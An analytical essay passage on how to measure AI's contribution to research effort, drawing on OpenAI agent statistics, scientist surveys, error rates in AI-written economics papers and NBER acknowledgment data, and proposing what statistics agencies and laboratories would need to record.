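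For the last row, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two- to four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. If AI did 46 percent of all the work and people moved to the rest, the same staff would get through 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as much. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably keep many of the ones they expect AI to fail. The success rate also depends on the kind of task, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers give better models harder tasks, the success rate could stay flat while AI's contribution grows.

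The earlier OpenAI report found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes leaves out AI's work on these tasks, and counting every success leaves out the human help. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, so people were still choosing what to work on.

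Measures of AI use have risen much faster than any plausible measure of research. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025. Nobody at the company suggests that research became 50 times as fast. Experiments per researcher, a measure closer to output, reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power for experiments than a year earlier. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these figures, because the tasks that AI can't do take up a growing share of researchers' time.

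### Converting hours saved into researchers

OpenAI's staff are an extreme case. The broadest evidence on scientists in general is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. It combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day. On average they report saving just under seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

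Suppose a scientist does 40 hours of research a week. If the work of those 40 hours would have taken 47 without AI, then

increase in research effort = 47/40 − 1 = 17.5 percent

If the scientist instead means that a 40-hour job now takes 33 hours, the increase is 21 percent. With a 50-hour week, the two figures are 14 and 16 percent.

The 17.5 percent figure is right only if scientists estimate the time saved correctly, they spend all of it on research, and an extra hour is as useful as an average one. They also have to subtract the time they spend checking what AI produces. If they forgot two hours of checking, the correct figure would be 12.5 percent.

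The calculation includes only people's time. If laboratories and equipment do not grow, a 17.5 percent increase in cognitive work becomes a 12 percent increase in effective researchers under the formula that gives that work a weight of 0.7. With λ = 0.75, that would raise TFP growth from 1.25 to about 1.36 percent at first. Steady progress requires research effort to grow by 4 percent a year, so the gain would equal a little under three years of that growth.

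Even 12 percent may be too high for experimental fields. The scientists in the Google study report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI helps a biologist think of ten experiments in a week when the laboratory can run only two, most of the hours saved add nothing to that year's discoveries. Codreanu and colleagues also find a shift toward safer questions, which a count of hours saved would not capture.

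Applied to the world's 10.7 million researchers, 17.5 percent is about 1.9 million people. That is nearly forty times the roughly 50,000 AI researchers estimated from actual use in the count based on computing power. Part of the gap could come from the survey, if scientists who like AI were more likely to answer it or overestimated their savings. The guess that 1 percent of AI use goes to research could also explain part of it.

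The estimate may depend most on how text is converted into hours of work. The computing estimate assumes that a model writes 300,000 tokens to do an hour of human work, a figure based on software agents working alone. A scientist who asks how to fix a statistical model may save an hour with a 1,000-token answer. The computing estimate also leaves out specialized models, such as those that predict protein structures, which surveyed scientists use about as much as coding assistants. The figure of 50,000 is probably too low for this kind of assistance, and 1.9 million is probably too high for the whole world.

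### Why another survey found a much larger gain

OpenAI's own study of scientists gives a much higher figure. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in a program that gives them ChatGPT for research. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer, and they did so more often when the work needed more expertise.

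The researchers also surveyed 251 of the participants, who estimated that they were about 1.9 times as productive with AI for work of the same quality, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. At that rate, they would do in a 40-hour week what would take 76 hours without AI. That saves 36 hours, five times the saving in the Google survey.

The two results could still be compatible. If AI makes scientists 1.9 times as fast at the tasks they use it for, and those tasks used to take about a third of their time, their research as a whole speeds up by roughly 18 percent. A 90 percent gain in research effort would require the same speed-up on every task, including bench work.

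There are also reasons to doubt the estimates themselves. All the participants had signed up for an AI program. About 45 percent said they had to spend time checking or correcting answers, according to a *Nature* report described in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objects in the same report that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts especially so. Ninety-eight percent of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this forecast can't be used to measure research effort today.

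Even perfectly accurate answers would not settle how much research effort has grown, because the result depends on whether we measure the old week's work or the new week's. The scientists in OpenAI's survey estimate that coding would take them almost three times as long without AI. Suppose coding used to take 10 hours of a 40-hour week. AI cuts those 10 hours to 3.3, so the old week's work now takes 33.3 hours, and effort has grown by 20 percent. But if the scientist still codes for 10 hours a week and writes three times as much code, the new week's work would take 60 hours without AI, so effort seems to have grown by 50 percent.

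Both calculations are correct, but one values the mix of tasks the scientist did before AI and the other values the mix done with it. Coding now takes less effort, so the scientist does more of it, including some that was not worth doing before. Counting the people needed to produce the same result without AI always uses the new mix, so it can give absurdly high numbers, such as the 150 million researchers who would have been needed to match AlphaFold by experiment. Using the old mix understates the gain because it gives no value to work that AI made possible. Economists have the same problem measuring consumer prices, because people buy more of whatever gets cheaper, and they often average the two results. Here the geometric mean would be about 34 percent (from the square root of 1.2 × 1.5).

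### Quality and the cost of checking

A count of papers, programs or completed tasks is useful only if the AI's work is about as good as a person's. Economics offers an unusually direct test because a project called APE has AI agents write entire research papers. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in *The Economist* reporting that David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of these papers. They found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated the paper's main result.

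*The Economist* also asked the firm Refine to check 100 papers that the top five economics journals accepted in 2026. AI models and a human reviewer found 4,158 problems in them, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods and definitions of a serious error. The journal papers had also been through months of refereeing, so a fairer comparison would use human first drafts.

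Severe errors reduce AI's contribution by more than the share of papers that have them, because someone has to check which papers are sound. Of the 1,000 APE papers, 158 had no severe error. If checking a paper takes a tenth of the time a person needs to write one, checking all 1,000 takes as much labor as writing 100, which leaves a net gain of 58 papers' worth of human work. If checking takes more than 16 percent of the writing time, it uses more labor than the AI papers save. This assumes that people do the checking and make no mistakes, and that a sound AI paper is as valuable as a human one.

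AI can do some of the checking. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, found that in economic theory AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not yet reliably replace the human judgment needed to find it. When Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI models reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method, mistakes by the AI and by the original researchers caused about equal shares of the discrepancies. With better models, the original researchers' mistakes caused more of the discrepancies. AI is therefore already a good research assistant for this kind of work, and any fixed discount for its errors would soon be out of date.

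Ideas seem to be a larger weakness. In one comparison, APE papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas and much less in execution. In another, Michele Zampa had an AI referee grade 981 AI papers and 41 human ones on qualities such as the novelty of the question. The AI papers did better in crowded fields, where they had more earlier research to draw on, while the human papers did equally well in all fields. An AI referee may have the same biases as an AI author, and 41 papers is a small sample. But if the pattern holds, AI adds the most research effort where many people are already working. The duplication parameter λ would then be lower for AI than a simple count of researchers suggests.

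Scientists already let AI influence what they study. In OpenAI's study, 68 percent of scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. In about 23 percent of the messages about ideas, they asked it to propose a research question, and in most of the others they brought their own question or idea. Chris Liao, a co-author of the study, points out that nobody yet knows how many of these ideas end up in finished papers.

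### Does AI replace research assistants?

AI adds to research effort only to the extent that it doesn't replace people. If a professor replaces two assistants with a model that does the same work, effort stays the same, although spending on AI rises and headcount falls. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, looked for signs of such replacement in the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued from 2018 to October 2026.

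The share of papers that thank a research assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 37 percent afterwards. Part of the fall may be a return to normal, because 2021 and 2022 had the highest shares in the series. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall is 2 to 2.5 points and borderline significant. Comparing the same authors before and after the release gives a larger fall of 3 to 5 points. Papers that still thank assistants name as many of them as before.

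Even if AI caused all of the fall from 40 to 37 percent, it replaced assistants on only about one in thirteen of the papers that would have had them. The link to AI is also weak. Authors now report using AI in about one paper in twenty, but outside the NBER's series on statistical methods, acknowledgments of assistants fell no more where such reports became common. In the methods series, authors thanked an assistant in only 2 of the 28 papers from 2026 (7 percent), down from 29 to 52 percent in earlier years, and mentioned AI in 8. Wallsten found this result after looking through every program, so it could be partly chance.

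Acknowledgments imperfectly record who did the work. They depend on customs about whom to thank, many authors probably use AI without mentioning it, and a paper may appear long after the assistants finished. Agents that can do multi-step analyses with little supervision arrived only in 2025. For economics up to 2026, then, it seems reasonable to add AI's contribution to the human workforce with little or no deduction for people replaced, but this could change quickly.

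Counting researchers can miss much of the work behind a study. A count for Wallsten's own study would record one economist and no assistants, even though Claude, Anthropic's model, carried it out under his direction and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. Reading the acknowledgments alone, at five minutes a paper, would have taken a person almost 1,000 hours, or nearly half a working year.

### How leaving out AI would distort research productivity

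An error in measuring research effort leads directly to an error in estimated research productivity. Suppose AI supplies just enough labor to hold TFP growth at 1.25 percent a year, while the human workforce grows by 1 percent a year. After 20 years, research productivity has fallen by 55 percent, but an economist who counted only people would find a fall of 18 percent.

The same economist would also get the wrong β/λ. The ratio is 3.2 when AI is included, but counting only people gives 1/1.25, or 0.8, which is also the central estimate for software. It would look as if ideas had become much easier to find when they had not.

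If AI arrives suddenly, research productivity seems to recover. In the earlier example, a one-off addition of AI doubled research effort and immediately raised TFP growth from 1.25 to 2.10 percent. Research productivity rose 68 percent measured by headcount but fell 16 percent measured by all effective researchers, because twice the effort produced only 1.68 times the progress.

Overcounting AI's work makes research productivity look lower than it is. If statisticians counted every eight hours of agent running time as a researcher's workday, OpenAI's research effort in August would be 4.1 times its human effort. Unless progress had sped up by the same factor, research productivity would seem to have fallen.

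Dividing total R&D spending by wages avoids the worst of both errors, but it misses the extra work AI does when it gets cheaper. If laboratories spend 1 percent of their budgets on AI this year and next, and each dollar buys 11 times as much work next year, the measure shows no change. It also leaves out free AI, which OpenAI's program for academics has already provided to 20,000 researchers in 33 countries.

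Growth accounting, the method economists use to calculate TFP itself, offers a way to include the fall in price:

growth of research effort = labor share × growth of human work + equipment share × growth of equipment + AI share × growth of AI work

Each input's share is its fraction of research spending. An 11-fold rise in AI work over a year is a continuous growth rate of 240 percent. If AI's share is 1 percent, it adds 2.4 percentage points to the growth of research effort that year, more than half of the 4 percent that steady progress requires. The formula assumes that laboratories divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on AI is worth as much to them as the last dollar spent on people. Free AI would therefore need an estimated price, and the formula works best when the shares change slowly.

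### What agencies and laboratories would have to record

To use this formula, statistics agencies would need R&D surveys that list AI as a separate expense, split between AI that helps with research and computing power for experiments. Employers would also have to report AI they get free or run on their own chips, with its list price and an estimate of its cost. Otherwise, the AI that developers use in their own research, where use is probably heaviest, would appear only as spending on chips and electricity.

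Spending has to be converted into an amount of work. Laboratories could record which models they used and the number of input and output tokens for each. Agencies could track the price of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. Tracking the price of tasks is harder than tracking the price of tokens, because a new model may need fewer tokens for the same task. Tasks that no earlier model could do have no earlier AI price for comparison, so the best substitute may be the cost of having a person do them.

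AI companies need a common list of research tasks. Google's study used a list from MIT FutureTech that covers many sciences. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents with a list from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six stages, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) breaks down 207,000 research sessions by field and task. If all three companies used the same list, outsiders could add up their figures and see which kinds of work AI is rarely used for.

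Measuring how much human work AI saves requires more than records of its use. A sample of laboratories could randomly assign similar tasks to researchers with and without AI, record everyone's time, including time spent checking and correcting, and have experts grade the results without knowing which ones involved AI. Repeating the experiment every year with both old and new kinds of tasks would give two estimates of growth, like those described earlier for coding. Time diaries would be a cheaper supplement, and more reliable than asking scientists to remember how many hours they saved.

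Laboratories would also have to report how many hypotheses are waiting to be tested after the AI has finished, how long they wait and how many experiments are completed. These figures would show whether faster thinking is leading to results. Employment records should separate assistants and technicians from senior researchers, so that agencies can see whether AI is replacing people in either group.

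OpenAI already tracks spending, running time, success rates and human interventions for most, but not all, of its internal use of AI agents. It says that it and other developers should have to publish their progress toward automating AI research, but such a rule would not cover other fields. A university chemistry department probably has no comparable records, and its scientists may be using several companies' models through personal accounts.
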